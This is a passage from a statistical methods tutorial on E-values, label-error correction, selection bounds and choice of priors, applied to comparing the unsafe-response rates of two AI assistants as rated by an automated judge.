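E-value = RR + √(RR · (RR − 1))

For 1.71, this is 1.71 + √(1.71 × 0.71), or 2.82. If the two factors are equal, an unmeasured confounder would need to be 2.82 times as common among A's users and multiply the risk by 2.82. If either factor is smaller than 2.82, the other has to be larger.

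The E-value for the estimate doesn't account for chance, so evaluators should also compute it for the confidence limit closer to 1. The lower limit of 1.29 has an E-value of about 1.9. A confounder of that strength could make the interval include 1, but couldn't explain away the estimate. If the interval already includes 1, the E-value for the limit is 1, because no confounding is needed to make it do so. This prevents results from small samples from looking stronger than they are. If one system gave 6 unsafe responses in 100 and another gave 2, the ratio of 3 would have an E-value of 5.45, but the interval would run from 0.6 to 14.5 and the E-value for the limit would be 1.

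Sometimes the relevant comparison is a value other than the null value of 1. If the company would replace A only for a true ratio of at least 1.25, the evaluators can divide 1.71 by 1.25 and use the result, 1.37, in the formula. A confounder with both ratios at 2.09 would be enough for the true ratio to be only 1.25.

Other measures need conversion. The *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the usual rules:

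- If the ratio is below 1, take its inverse before applying the formula.
- If the result is an odds ratio and the outcome occurs in less than 15 percent of cases, treat it as a risk ratio.
- If the outcome is more common, use the square root of the odds ratio.

The last rule matters for jailbreak tests because their success rates are often high. For example, success rates of 60 and 40 percent give an odds ratio of 2.25, whose square root, 1.5, equals the risk ratio. The correct E-value is 2.4, but an analyst who put the odds ratio straight into the formula would get 3.9.

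The E-value also depends on whether we count safe or unsafe conversations. In the same logs, 88 percent of A's conversations and 93 percent of B's were safe. The ratio of the safe rates is 1.06, with an E-value of 1.30, compared with 2.82 for the unsafe rates. Both E-values are correct, because a confounder that triples a small risk barely changes the much larger chance of a safe conversation. But E-values from a report on "safety rates" aren't comparable with those from a report on attack success rates.

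K and R describe all the unmeasured confounders together, so it is a mistake to look only for a single factor that reaches the E-value. Two independent factors, each with both ratios equal to 2, can produce a combined bias factor of 1.33 × 1.33 = 1.78, which is enough to explain away 1.71 even though each factor's ratios are well below the E-value of 2.82.

### Criticisms of the E-value

The E-value depends only on the observed ratio. Suppose that one evaluation compares raw logs, another adjusts for language, topic and past violations, and both report a ratio of 1.71. Both have an E-value of 2.82, but a confounder of that strength is less plausible after the adjustment, since it must act over and above the recorded factors. Evidence about whether such a confounder exists has to come from outside the formula. However, Barrette, Higuera and Wherry (2024), in *Assessment of the E-value in the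 presence of bias amplification*, warn that balancing two groups on recorded characteristics may not balance them on unrecorded ones.

Ding and VanderWeele consider a table of corrected estimates over many values of K and R, including extreme ones, most informative. They propose the single number as a minimum, arguing that every observational study should report how much confounding would explain away its estimate and its confidence limit. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that the E-value can be misused and that a survey by Blum and colleagues found examples. They add that 52 of the survey's 69 comparison papers, which did not report E-values, did not discuss unmeasured confounding. This is a good argument for doing some sensitivity analysis, but it doesn't show that readers interpret E-values well.

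No particular E-value separates robust results from fragile ones, and researchers have drawn the line in very different places. Xiang and colleagues examined four medical studies that reported E-values, three of which used them to draw a conclusion about unmeasured confounding. The study of smoking and lung disease reported E-values from 1.83 to 3.69 and concluded that it was not very plausible that confounding could nullify the associations. The study of weight loss and back pain reported E-values from 1.32 to 1.92 and described its results as moderately robust. Xiang and colleagues also asked four language models whether confounding could explain the results. For the E-value of 1.83, all four answered "possibly". For 3.69, two answered "unlikely" and two "possibly".

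An invented E-value threshold can be almost meaningless. *Geotemporospatial and causal inferential epidemiological overview and survey of USA cannabis*, a study of cancer rates, describes 1.25 as the E-value typically required of potentially causal effects, but a risk ratio of about 1.04 is enough to reach it. If B's rate is 7.0 percent, A would pass with a rate of 7.3 percent.

Another objection is that the E-value does not account for how common the confounder is. It is calculated using the shares that would bias the ratio most. For the E-value of 2.82, the factor would be present in all of A's conversations and 35 percent of B's. If it were present in 10 percent of A's conversations and 3.5 percent of B's, K would still be 2.82, but the factor would have to multiply the risk by about 19 to explain away the ratio. The E-value therefore makes results look more vulnerable to rare confounders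 than they are. Ding and VanderWeele consider it an advantage that the E-value needs fewer parameters, since Schlesselman's formula requires the analyst to know the shares. When evaluators can estimate the shares, as they sometimes can for deliberate probing, the simple bias factor is more informative.

The E-value also covers only confounding, a limit that Ding and VanderWeele state for their method. *Quantifying possible bias in clinical and epidemiological studies with quantitative bias analysis* (Brown, Hunnicutt and colleagues, 2024) lists measurement error and selection into the study alongside confounding as sources of bias. Label error that differs between A and B can produce the whole observed ratio even without a confounder, so evaluators should correct the ratio for it before computing an E-value.

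### Incidents that nobody reported

The same problem is harder to handle with public lists of AI incidents. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) propose using sources such as the AI Incident Database to study whether a failure is more likely to cause harm when a system acts with less human oversight. Organizations that automate heavily may differ from others in their willingness to take risks, their size or the scrutiny they receive, so the authors suggest reporting an E-value. Because such databases favor highly visible events, they also suggest Manski's bounds, which allow for the worst that the missing cases could contain. They describe both methods in one paragraph and apply neither to data.

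The following invented figures show what the proposal would involve. Suppose that a database holds 100 failures of highly automated systems, of which 60 caused harm, and 100 failures of closely supervised systems, of which 30 did. The ratio is 2 and the E-value is 3.41. Now suppose that a share ρ of all failures in each group went unreported. If none of those caused harm, the true harm rate is (1 − ρ) times the reported one. If all of them did, it is higher by ρ:

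(1 − ρ) · reported rate ≤ true rate ≤ (1 − ρ) · reported rate + ρ

The difference between the groups is smallest when the missing failures were harmless in the automated group and harmful in the supervised one:

| Failures unreported | Harm rate, highly automated | Harm rate, closely supervised | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| 10% | 54% to 64% | 27% to 37% | 17 to 37 |
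| 20% | 48% to 68% | 24% to 44% | 4 to 44 |
| 30% | 42% to 72% | 21% to 51% | −9 to 51 |
| 50% | 30% to 80% | 15% to 65% | −35 to 65 |

The interval for the difference is 2ρ wide, and it includes zero once about 23 percent of failures are missing. The missing share is probably far higher for voluntary reports of AI failures, so these bounds would rarely show that automation makes harm more likely. An analyst could narrow the bounds by assuming, for example, that unreported failures are no more harmful than reported ones.

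The E-value doesn't account for bias from how cases enter the database. Suppose the true harm rate is 20 percent in both groups and every harmful failure is recorded. If the database also includes 1 in 6 harmless failures of automated systems but 7 in 12 harmless failures of systems under close supervision, perhaps because a supervisor logs them, it will show exactly the reported harm rates of 60 and 30 percent. Selective recording produces this difference without any confounder, and the E-value stays at 3.41 however many cases are missing.

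Srivastava and Sah also point out that analysts need to know how many deployments the incidents came from to turn counts into rates. Even with that number, unequal reporting distorts the comparison. If half of the incidents at automated systems become public but only a quarter of those elsewhere do, the automated systems will appear to have twice the incident rate even if the true rates are equal.

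Contrary to their description, a confounder can explain away a result without reaching the E-value for both the exposure and the outcome, because a higher ratio for one can make up for a lower ratio for the other. For an observed ratio of 2, the E-value is 3.41, but a confounder with ratios of 10 and 2.25 could also explain it away.

### Outcomes seen only for selected cases

In the incident data, the outcomes are missing because nobody reported them. In other evaluations, an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. A bank learns whether an applicant defaults only if it grants the loan. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge releases the defendant before trial. A company may learn whether an output was unsafe only if a reviewer chose to audit it. If an unrecorded factor influenced the decision and is also related to the outcome, the visible cases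 are a misleading sample.

Methods based on risk ratios aren't ideal here because they work best for yes-or-no outcomes, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes. For average effects, the book favors a more direct approach that limits how far the unseen outcomes can differ from the seen ones. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) uses this idea to evaluate predictive algorithms.

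Let x stand for a case's recorded features and Y for its true outcome, with Y = 1 for a positive such as an unsafe output or a default. Let μ(x) be the share of positives among the observed cases with features x, and μ′(x) the unknown share among the unobserved ones. The analyst assumes that the gap between them has limits:

δmin(x) ≤ μ′(x) − μ(x) ≤ δmax(x)

Setting both limits to zero means that there is no unmeasured confounding. At the other extreme, allowing μ′(x) to take any value from 0 to 1 gives Manski's worst-case bounds. In between, a convenient choice is to limit the ratio:

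Γmin · μ(x) ≤ μ′(x) ≤ Γmax · μ(x)

If a share π(x) of the cases with features x is unobserved, the overall share of positives among all cases with those features is (1 − π(x)) · μ(x) + π(x) · μ′(x). Substituting the two limits for μ′(x) gives the bounds on the overall share.

Suppose that an automatic filter flags 200 of 1,000 conversations, and that reviewers choose which conversations to audit. The filter's verdict is the only recorded feature. The evaluators assume that unaudited conversations are between half and twice as likely to be unsafe as audited ones with the same verdict:

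| | Filter flags | Filter passes |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 200 | 800 |
| Audited | 100 | 200 |
| Unsafe among the audited | 40 (40%) | 10 (5%) |
| Unsafe among the unaudited, possible range | 20 to 80 | 15 to 60 |
| Unsafe in total, possible range | 60 to 120 | 25 to 70 |

The overall unsafe rate is lowest when both columns are at their minimums. The filter's true positive rate (sensitivity) is lowest when the first column is at its minimum and the second is at its maximum, which gives 60 / (60 + 70), or 46 percent. Accuracy also reaches its extremes when one column is at its minimum and the other is at its maximum.

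| Measure | If audited cases are typical | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate | 12.0% | 8.5% to 19.0% |
| True positive rate | 66.7% | 46.2% to 82.8% |
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 79.0% to 89.5% |

Evaluators who sample by the judge's verdict scale up each column. Doing that here would give only the middle column. That would be correct if the reviewers had chosen at random within each verdict, but they used their own judgment.

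With many features, nobody can fill in such a table by hand. Rambachan and colleagues use machine learning to estimate μ(x) and π(x) on one part of the data, then compute the bounds on another part, with a correction that reduces the influence of errors in those estimates. Accuracy and mean squared error are averages over all cases, so their bounds can be computed with a formula. The true positive rate has unknown numbers in both its numerator and its denominator, so finding its bounds requires linear programming, a standard optimization method. In a simulation with 5,000 cases and 500 features, the error in their estimated upper limit for the predicted risk was 1.9 percent larger than if they had known μ(x) and π(x) exactly, compared with 18.4 percent larger without the correction.

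The analyst can also derive the limits from data instead of a chosen ratio, for example by using a proxy outcome that is available for every case, such as whether the user reported the conversation. The analyst assumes that the proxy agrees with the truth equally often among audited and unaudited cases. If it agrees in 95 percent of cases and users reported 3 percent of the unaudited conversations, between 2 and 8 percent of the unaudited conversations are unsafe. The share is 2 percent if all the reports were mistaken and users missed another 2 percent that were unsafe, and 8 percent if all the reports were right and users missed another 5 percent.

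Randomly assigning cases to reviewers can also narrow the range of possible true rates. Suppose one reviewer audits 90 percent of her conversations and finds that 8 percent of all those assigned to her are unsafe. The true rate is then between 8 and 18 percent, because any share of the 10 percent she skipped could be unsafe. A second reviewer audits only half of his but is better at picking out unsafe ones, and he finds that 9 percent of all those assigned to him are unsafe, which gives a range of 9 to 59 percent. Because the conversations were randomly assigned, both ranges apply to the same true rate, apart from sampling error, and together they narrow it to between 9 and 18 percent.

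### The method applied to bank loans

Rambachan and colleagues tried the method on 372,346 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and 2.0 percent of those loans defaulted within five months. Some applicants turned down the bank's offer, perhaps because a competitor had made a better one, so the applicants who took a loan may differ from the rest in ways the bank didn't record. The researchers assumed that applicants without a loan would have been between 1 and Γmax times as likely to default as similar applicants with one.

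A score built to allow for a Γmax of 2 often ranked applicants differently from one built only on funded loans. If the bank lent only to the one-third of applicants with the lowest predicted risk, switching scores would change the decision for 10.1 percent of all applications.

They then evaluated a fixed credit score using measures including the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities and the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

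| Measure | No unmeasured confounding | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.143 | 0.138 to 0.182 (Γmax = 2) |
| AUC | 0.637 | 0.575 to 0.705 (Γmax = 1.5) |

The bounds leave the score's quality fairly uncertain, but even the lowest AUC is better than guessing. The mean squared errors are surprisingly high for such a rare outcome. Predicting a 2 percent risk for everyone would give an error of about 0.02 on the funded loans, so either the score's probabilities were badly calibrated or the evaluation data contained many more defaults. The figures are more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about credit scores.

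The comparison between income groups resembles a comparison between two AI systems. Assuming no unmeasured confounding, the mean squared error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. The bounds for the two groups don't overlap until Γmax reaches 1.69. The score could be equally accurate for both groups only if applicants without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar applicants with loans.

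Even that would not be enough if the confounding were similar in both groups. The bounds overlap when the error takes its highest value for richer applicants and its lowest for poorer ones. Among applicants with low predicted risk, missing loans would then be riskier than observed ones in the richer group but not in the poorer group. The finding is therefore more robust than it appears from the figure of 1.69 alone. The choice of metric matters more, since the AUC was almost the same for both groups (0.603 for richer applicants and 0.616 for poorer ones) even without allowing for confounding.

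### Limiting the selection instead of the outcomes

Other methods limit how strongly an unrecorded factor influenced the selection. In Rosenbaum's model, the odds of selection for two cases with the same recorded features may differ by at most a factor Γ. In the marginal sensitivity model, a case's odds of selection may differ by at most a factor Λ from the average odds for its recorded features. For assistants A and B, the selection is the user's choice of assistant. With 1,000 conversations in each log, users probe in 400 of A's and 100 of B's, so the odds that a probing conversation is with A are 4 to 1. For the other conversations, the odds are 600 to 900, or 2 to 3. These odds differ by a factor of 6, so Γ must be at least 6 to allow for this confounder. The overall odds are 1 to 1, so Λ must be at least 4. Unlike the bounding factor, neither model limits the confounder's effect on the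 outcome, so their bounds are needlessly wide when an analyst has good reason to think that effect is small.

Rambachan and colleagues show that both models imply limits on the unseen outcomes. By Bayes' rule, if the true outcome shifts the odds of an audit by at most a factor of 2, the unsafe rate among unaudited cases is between half and twice the rate among similar audited ones. When unsafe outcomes are common, this range is wider than the marginal sensitivity model implies. For example, if 40 percent of audited cases are unsafe, the range allows up to 80 percent among similar unaudited ones. But the model also limits the safe share, which can't fall below half of 60 percent, or 30 percent, so the unsafe share can be at most 70 percent.

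Rambachan and colleagues prefer to set limits on the outcomes directly, because it is hard to reason about how unrecorded factors influenced past decisions by judges, doctors or loan applicants, especially when several people had a say. But in an internal audit, a company that knows how its reviewers pick conversations may find it easier to set limits on how much unrecorded factors influenced the selection than to guess how unsafe the unread conversations are.

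## Choosing ranges and priors for the unknown parameters

Corrections for label error and for confounding both need numbers that can't be estimated from the logs, such as the judge's specificity or the share of users who probe for unsafe output. For each of these bias parameters, the analyst chooses a range of possible values or a prior (a probability distribution over those values), and this choice can matter more than the amount of data.

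### What a larger log leaves uncertain

Suppose the judge labels 100,000 of A's conversations instead of 1,000 and again flags 12 percent, while the evaluators keep the same calibration set of 200 cases:

| Conversations judged | Uncorrected interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0% to 14.0% | 2.4% to 13.0% |
| 100,000 | 11.8% to 12.2% | 3.1% to 12.3% |

The uncorrected interval becomes ten times narrower, but the corrected one shrinks only from 10.6 to 9.2 points, because the calibration set is no larger.

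*On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) derives a general result that, with enough data, the analyst can locate the identified set, but the prior still affects which values inside it look more likely.

### Values from a calibration set

A calibration set from the same study is usually the best source for ranges and priors. Lash and colleagues recommend spending a substantial share of a study's resources on one, even if that means a smaller main sample.

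The analyst can turn these counts into a beta distribution, which describes a quantity between 0 and 1. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b) and narrows as a and b grow. The analyst can start from the uniform Beta(1, 1) and add the judge's correct verdicts to a and its mistakes to b. The judge flagged 42 of 50 unsafe conversations, which gives Beta(43, 9) for sensitivity, with a 95 percent range of 0.71 to 0.92. It passed 141 of 150 safe ones, which gives Beta(142, 10) for specificity, with a range of 0.89 to 0.97.

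Even the uniform starting point pulls both rates slightly toward one half. With the means of these two distributions, A's corrected rate is 7.1 percent instead of 7.7. The prior puts only about 1 percent probability on specificities below 0.88, which are incompatible with the log.

These distributions treat the human labels as the truth. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* points out that if the humans make mistakes, the estimated rates measure the judge's agreement with them rather than its accuracy. An analyst who knows the humans' error rates can correct for them, provided that the humans and the judge err independently. Otherwise, repeating the analysis with more than one set of labels is safer. When a second rater relabeled A's calibration set, the judge's specificity was 0.91 or 0.97 depending on how the evaluators resolved disagreements. Beta(142, 10) doesn't reflect the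 uncertainty from that choice.

*The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that reads head scans, puts priors on the accuracy of the radiologists' consensus. The prior on sensitivity is Beta(92, 8), which has a mean of 0.92. But the accompanying grid includes only 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, so most of the prior lies below the grid's lowest value. The two analyses therefore assume different sensitivities, and readers can't treat one as a check on the other.

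### Values from another study

An analyst without a calibration set may borrow error rates from another study of the same judge. That study's confidence interval is then too narrow, because it leaves out differences between the two settings, which can be large. In Fiedler's experiment, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a Youden's J of 0.64 on one model's mathematics answers, with an interval of 0.55 to 0.73, but only 0.18 on the same model's biology answers. A prior based on the mathematics results alone would have given the biology value almost no probability.

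One way to widen the prior is to add the variance between settings to the sampling variance. Suppose another team found that the judge passed 470 of 500 safe conversations, a specificity of 0.94 with a standard error of 0.011. Suppose also that its specificity on several earlier logs varied with a standard deviation of 0.02. The combined standard deviation is √(0.011² + 0.02²), or about 0.023. To find the beta distribution with mean x and standard deviation s, the analyst can use the formulas in *Probabilistic bias analysis for exposure misclassification of household income by neighbourhood*:

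a = x · [x(1 − x)/s² − 1]

b = (1 − x) · [x(1 − x)/s² − 1]

This gives roughly Beta(102, 6.5). The 500 borrowed cases are therefore worth only about 109 cases from A's own log.

An analyst sometimes also has reason to move the center of the prior. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer, partly because judge and model make the same mistakes. If sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the judge marks as wrong, an analyst who takes its value from tests on strong models should lower it for a weak model.

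### Asking experts

When there are no validation data, analysts often ask experts. *Unsafe Injection Is Associated with Higher HIV Testing after Bayesian Adjustment* (Navadeh, Mirzazadeh and colleagues, 2020) examined whether unsafe injection affected the risk of going without an HIV test among 601 people in San Francisco who injected drugs. People who know little about how HIV spreads may be more likely both to inject unsafely and to skip testing, but the study had not recorded what participants knew.

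Two experts each gave 95 percent intervals for three parameters: the share of unsafe injectors with too little knowledge, the same share among other injectors, and the risk ratio between too little knowledge and going untested. For the two shares, the researchers chose beta distributions whose 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles matched the interval limits. For the risk ratio, they put a normal distribution on its logarithm. The mean was the average of the logs of the two limits, and the standard deviation was the difference between those logs divided by 3.92, because a 95 percent normal interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide.

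| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Too little knowledge, unsafe injectors | about 5% | about 30% |
| Too little knowledge, other injectors | about 3% | about 15% |
| Risk ratio for going untested | 1.1 to 2.2 | 1.1 to 5.0 |
| Corrected ratio, unsafe against other injectors | 0.95 (0.84 to 1.08) | 0.82 (0.64 to 0.99) |

Before the correction, the ratio was 0.96, with an interval of 0.89 to 1.03. The finding in the paper's title therefore depends on the second expert. The experts' distributions for the two shares did not overlap, so at least one expert was wrong. The study's data can't show which was right, but Navadeh and colleagues suspect the first was overconfident. They recommend asking several experts and reviewing the literature.

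An analyst who consults more than one expert has to decide how to combine their answers. *Appendix 1*, a published script that derives priors from experts' guesses, averages the answers. Three experts put the sensitivity of one measurement at 0.96, 0.75 and 0.90. Averaging their lower and upper limits gives a range of 0.81 to 0.93, which excludes the best guesses of two of the three. Picking an expert at random for each draw and sampling from that expert's distribution would be better, because it preserves the disagreement.

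Lash and colleagues warn that experts tend to be overconfident and may favor the answer they hope for, so analysts should also read the literature themselves. But experts don't always give ranges that are too narrow. In one set of clinical trials, *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* found that opinion-based distributions of bias were wider than data-based ones, with median standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.09. When the experts saw the data-based distributions first, the median standard deviation for their numerical estimates fell to 0.10.

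### Turning a range into a distribution

Sometimes the analyst has only a range, such as a specificity between 0.89 and 0.97. The most cautious option is to compute bounds and leave it at that. A probabilistic analysis also needs a shape, and the shape affects the result. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.84, A's true rate is below 5 percent only if specificity is below 0.918. The probability of this differs between four priors that cover roughly the same range:

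| Prior for specificity | Below 0.89 | 0.89 to 0.90 | Below 0.918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0.89 to 0.97 | 0% | 12.5% | 35% |
| Trapezoidal, flat from 0.92 to 0.95 | 0% | 3.0% | 24% |
| Triangular, with its peak at 0.94 | 0% | 2.5% | 20% |
| Beta(142, 10) | 2.5% | 3.2% | 20% |

The uniform prior is the hardest to defend because it rules out 0.889 but makes 0.891 as likely as 0.94. The triangular and trapezoidal priors fall gradually to zero, but they still exclude everything outside the range. A hard cutoff is reasonable at a logical limit such as 1, but the evaluators aren't that certain about 0.89. A beta distribution covers every value from 0 to 1 and, unlike a normal distribution, can't produce a specificity above 1. If both of its parameters are below 1, it has peaks at 0 and 1, so Lash and colleagues advise plotting a prior before using it.

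They knew of one published comparison of shapes with the same center and spread, which found little difference. A prior's tails can still matter a great deal. *Effect of alcohol consumption on breast cancer* corrected an odds ratio of 1.05 for misreported drinking, using three shapes:

| Prior | Same error rates in both groups | Different but correlated error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Triangular | 1.96 (1.20 to 6.01) | 1.93 (0.67 to 10.07) |
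| Beta | 1.82 (1.20 to 3.38) | 2.99 (1.44 to 17.74) |
| Logit-logistic | 2.29 (1.23 to 11.84) | 3.65 (1.16 to 17.42) |

When the error rates are equal, the upper limit ranges from 3.38 to 11.84. When they differ, only the triangular prior gives an interval that includes 1.

The lower limits in the middle column are also suspicious. The uncorrected interval was 0.57 to 1.91, so the data alone didn't show whether drinking raises or lowers the risk. Columbia Public Health's *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis of Misclassification* cites a proof that correcting for independent error with equal rates can't make the direction of an association more certain, so the corrected intervals probably leave out sampling error.

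Fixing a parameter at a single value is a stronger assumption than giving it a range or a prior. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* gives the sensitivity of medical records a trapezoidal prior from 0.75 to 0.95, but fixes specificity at 1 because false diagnoses of stress seemed unlikely. Doing the same for a safety judge would leave out any uncertainty about specificity, the parameter that matters most when unsafe cases are rare.

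### Error rates that move together

Comparing assistants A and B requires a prior for the judge's specificity on each. Drawing the two values independently implies that the judge's specificity on A's conversations gives no information about its specificity on B's. This is implausible because the same judge labels both, and even less plausible if the assistants write similarly.

Suppose that earlier studies suggest a specificity of 0.96 on each assistant, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that sensitivity is 0.84 on both. The corrected rates are then 10.0 percent for A and 3.8 percent for B. Before any allowance for sampling error, the 95 percent range for the difference depends on the correlation between the two specificities:

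| Correlation | A's rate minus B's, in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 to 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 to 8.5 |
| 0.8 | 4.8 to 7.7 |
| 1 | 6.1 to 6.4 |

Few people have a sense of what the correlation should be. Lash and colleagues suggest rewriting the model so that its parameters are roughly independent. Here the analyst could use one parameter for the judge's general strictness and another for the gap between its specificities on A and B. If each specificity has standard deviation s and their correlation is r, the gap's standard deviation is s · √[2(1 − r)]. A correlation of 0.8 therefore means the two specificities probably differ by no more than about 1.2 points. Evaluators can compare that figure with gaps measured on other pairs of systems.

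Such gaps can be much larger. In biology, Fiedler found that Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. Highly correlated priors with the same center don't allow for a gap this large. Even a correlation of 1 doesn't imply equal error rates, since one specificity could always be three points above the other.

*Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* (Ghoreishi, Kurth and colleagues, 2026) shows how much assumptions about error rates can affect a corrected estimate. Among self-described vegetarians, 68 percent reported eating meat, poultry or fish when asked what they had eaten on one or two specific days. The researchers corrected the odds ratio between a vegetarian diet and low bone density for this error. The corrected ratio was 2.16 (interval 1.06 to 4.94) when they assumed equal error rates for people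 with and without low bone density, and 1.33 (interval 0.45 to 3.54) when they let the rates differ. Adding a correlation of 0.8 narrowed the intervals without changing the conclusions.

### Comparing a hidden confounder with a recorded one

Analysts can estimate error rates from human labels, but they can't measure the strength of a factor that the logs don't record. They therefore often compare it with a recorded factor. *The sensitivity of linear regression coefficients' confidence limits* (Hosman, Hansen and Holland, 2010) calls this benchmarking. An example in the software package sensemakr, about refugees from Darfur, uses gender as the benchmark for unrecorded factors such as wealth.

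The package implements a method by Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*. For a difference estimated by linear regression, they measure a confounder by two shares. R²_D is the share of the remaining variation in the choice of assistant that the confounder explains, and R²_Y is the same for the outcome. "Remaining" means after accounting for the recorded factors and, for the outcome, the assistant as well. The size of the bias is:

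bias = standard error · √(degrees of freedom) · √[R²_Y · R²_D / (1 − R²_D)]

Suppose that the logs record past violations on each account, and that A's unsafe rate is still 5.0 points above B's after adjusting for them. The standard error is 1.3 points and there are about 2,000 degrees of freedom, so the standard error times the square root of the degrees of freedom is about 58 points. Suppose also that past violations explain 2.4 percent of the variation in both the choice of assistant and the outcome. A hidden factor, such as intent, that explained the same two shares could account for 1.4 points of the difference, leaving 3.6. Doubling both shares would leave 2.1 points, and tripling them would leave 0.7. Both shares would have to be about 8.2 percent to remove the whole difference. Cinelli and Hazlett call this figure the robustness value.

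The evaluators would then have to argue that intent is less than about three and a half times as strong as past violations, which they can't establish from the formula. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that the bias from recorded factors is not necessarily a guide to the bias from unrecorded ones. Companies log what is easy to log, and intent may well matter more than anything in the record.

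The benchmark is also hard to measure correctly. sensemakr's *The Risks of Informal Benchmarking* shows that informal comparisons with a recorded factor can give clearly wrong answers, partly because the hidden factor distorts the apparent strength of the recorded one. Suppose both past violations and risky intent lead users to A. Among users who chose A, those without past violations are then more likely to have had risky intent, so past violations will look less dangerous than they are. Cinelli and Hazlett derive formal bounds that avoid this error.

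Even with the formal bounds, "as strong as past violations" is hard to interpret. The comparison concerns only the part of intent that the recorded factors don't capture, and *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias* (2023) describes how hard it is to reason about such a remainder.

When whole organizations choose an assistant for their staff, a confounder that acts on organizations can't explain why conversations within one organization differ, so it can explain only a limited share of the variation between individual conversations. Equal values of the two shares then no longer mean equal strength. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) shows that the usual robustness value can make the comparison between assistants look more fragile than it is. Adding each organization's averages of the individual-level factors to the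 regression corrects the problem when the benchmark is a factor that also acts on organizations.

### How often the decision reverses

A tipping point shows how large an error would have to be to change a decision, but not how likely such an error is. *Bayesian Sensitivity of Causal Inference Estimators under Evidence-Based Priors* (Dhawan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore draws violations of an assumption from a prior and counts how often the decision reverses. The 20 percent probability that A's true rate is below 5 percent is the same kind of figure. The paper also reports the average size of the violations that reverse the decision, on a scale where values near 1 mean a tiny violation is enough.

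One paper applied sensitivity analysis to a comparison of two diabetes drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, based on patients' Reddit posts. A worst-case analysis of unmeasured confounding gave scores of 0.98 or 0.99 for every recorded characteristic, so the scores didn't help show where the comparison was weakest. Under the paper's prior, confounding reversed the decision in 31 to 42 percent of draws, but that prior had to be chosen by judgment because no database records hidden confounding.

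Earlier studies could inform the priors for assumptions about observable quantities. One such assumption concerned how often patients over 45 lost weight on semaglutide. Violations of it reversed the decision in 3 percent of draws from a uniform prior and 67 percent of draws from an evidence-based one. The more realistic prior made the decision look much less secure, even though the paper argues that worst-case analysis is too pessimistic.

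The average size of a violation can also be misleading if reported alone. For the patients' weights, 99 percent of draws from the evidence-based prior reversed the decision because the violations in that prior were large, even though the score was only 0.14, which suggests a robust decision. Dhawan and colleagues recommend reporting both the score and the percentage of draws that reverse the decision.

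### The objection that analysts can choose their result

Because the prior has so much influence, an analyst who wants a particular answer can often find a reasonable-looking prior that gives it. Lash, Ahern and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Analysis Gone Bad*, think most misuse of bias analysis is unintentional but some may be deliberate. The probability that assistant A's true rate is below 5 percent is 20 percent with the Beta(142, 10) prior. It rises to about 32 percent if the analyst gives the calibration cases for specificity half weight, and to 35 percent with the uniform prior. A company that wanted to release A could defend either change as caution, since both express greater uncertainty about the judge.

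Analysts can limit this freedom by fixing the priors and the reasons for them before they see the results. Columbia Public Health quotes Greenland's standard that a credible prior "has an explicit rationale and is plausible for all concerned parties". Analysts should calculate the tipping point only after fixing the priors because, as Lash and colleagues warn, knowing which values would overturn a result can influence which values they find plausible. A prior fixed in advance can still be wrong, as happened with at least one of the two HIV experts.

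It helps to publish results under several priors, including one that a critic would choose, and to vary at least their center and spread. If every reasonable prior leads to the same decision, readers don't need to agree on one. Otherwise, they can see which assumption the decision depends on.

The tipping point lets readers judge the result without accepting anyone's prior. Alongside its probabilistic results, the study of stress and skin disease also reports how much undocumented stress there would have to be for the data to fit true hazard ratios of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5. For A, the evaluators can report that the judge's specificity would have to be below about 0.918 for the true rate to be below 5 percent. Readers can then compare that threshold with other evidence about the judge.

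## Combining label error, confounding and sampling error

Label error and confounding both affect the comparison of assistants A and B, so correcting for only one of them leaves the other in the result. The observed ratio of A's unsafe rate to B's is 1.71. Earlier calculations supplied two versions of the judge's error rates on B. They also supplied a confounding factor of 1.5, which assumes that users probe for unsafe output in 40 percent of A's conversations and 10 percent of B's, and that probing triples the risk. The ratio of A's true rate to B's is then:

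| Judge's error rates | No confounding | Confounding factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for A and B (Se 0.84, Sp 0.94) | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Separate for B (Se 0.50, Sp 0.98) | 0.74 | 0.49 |

In every cell of the table, A is either several times as unsafe as B or safer than B, but correcting for confounding alone gives a ratio of 1.14, which suggests that the assistants are about equally safe. The judge's error rates on B change the ratio by a factor of eight and the confounder changes it by a factor of 1.5, so the evaluators would learn more from labeling B's conversations than from studying what its users wanted.

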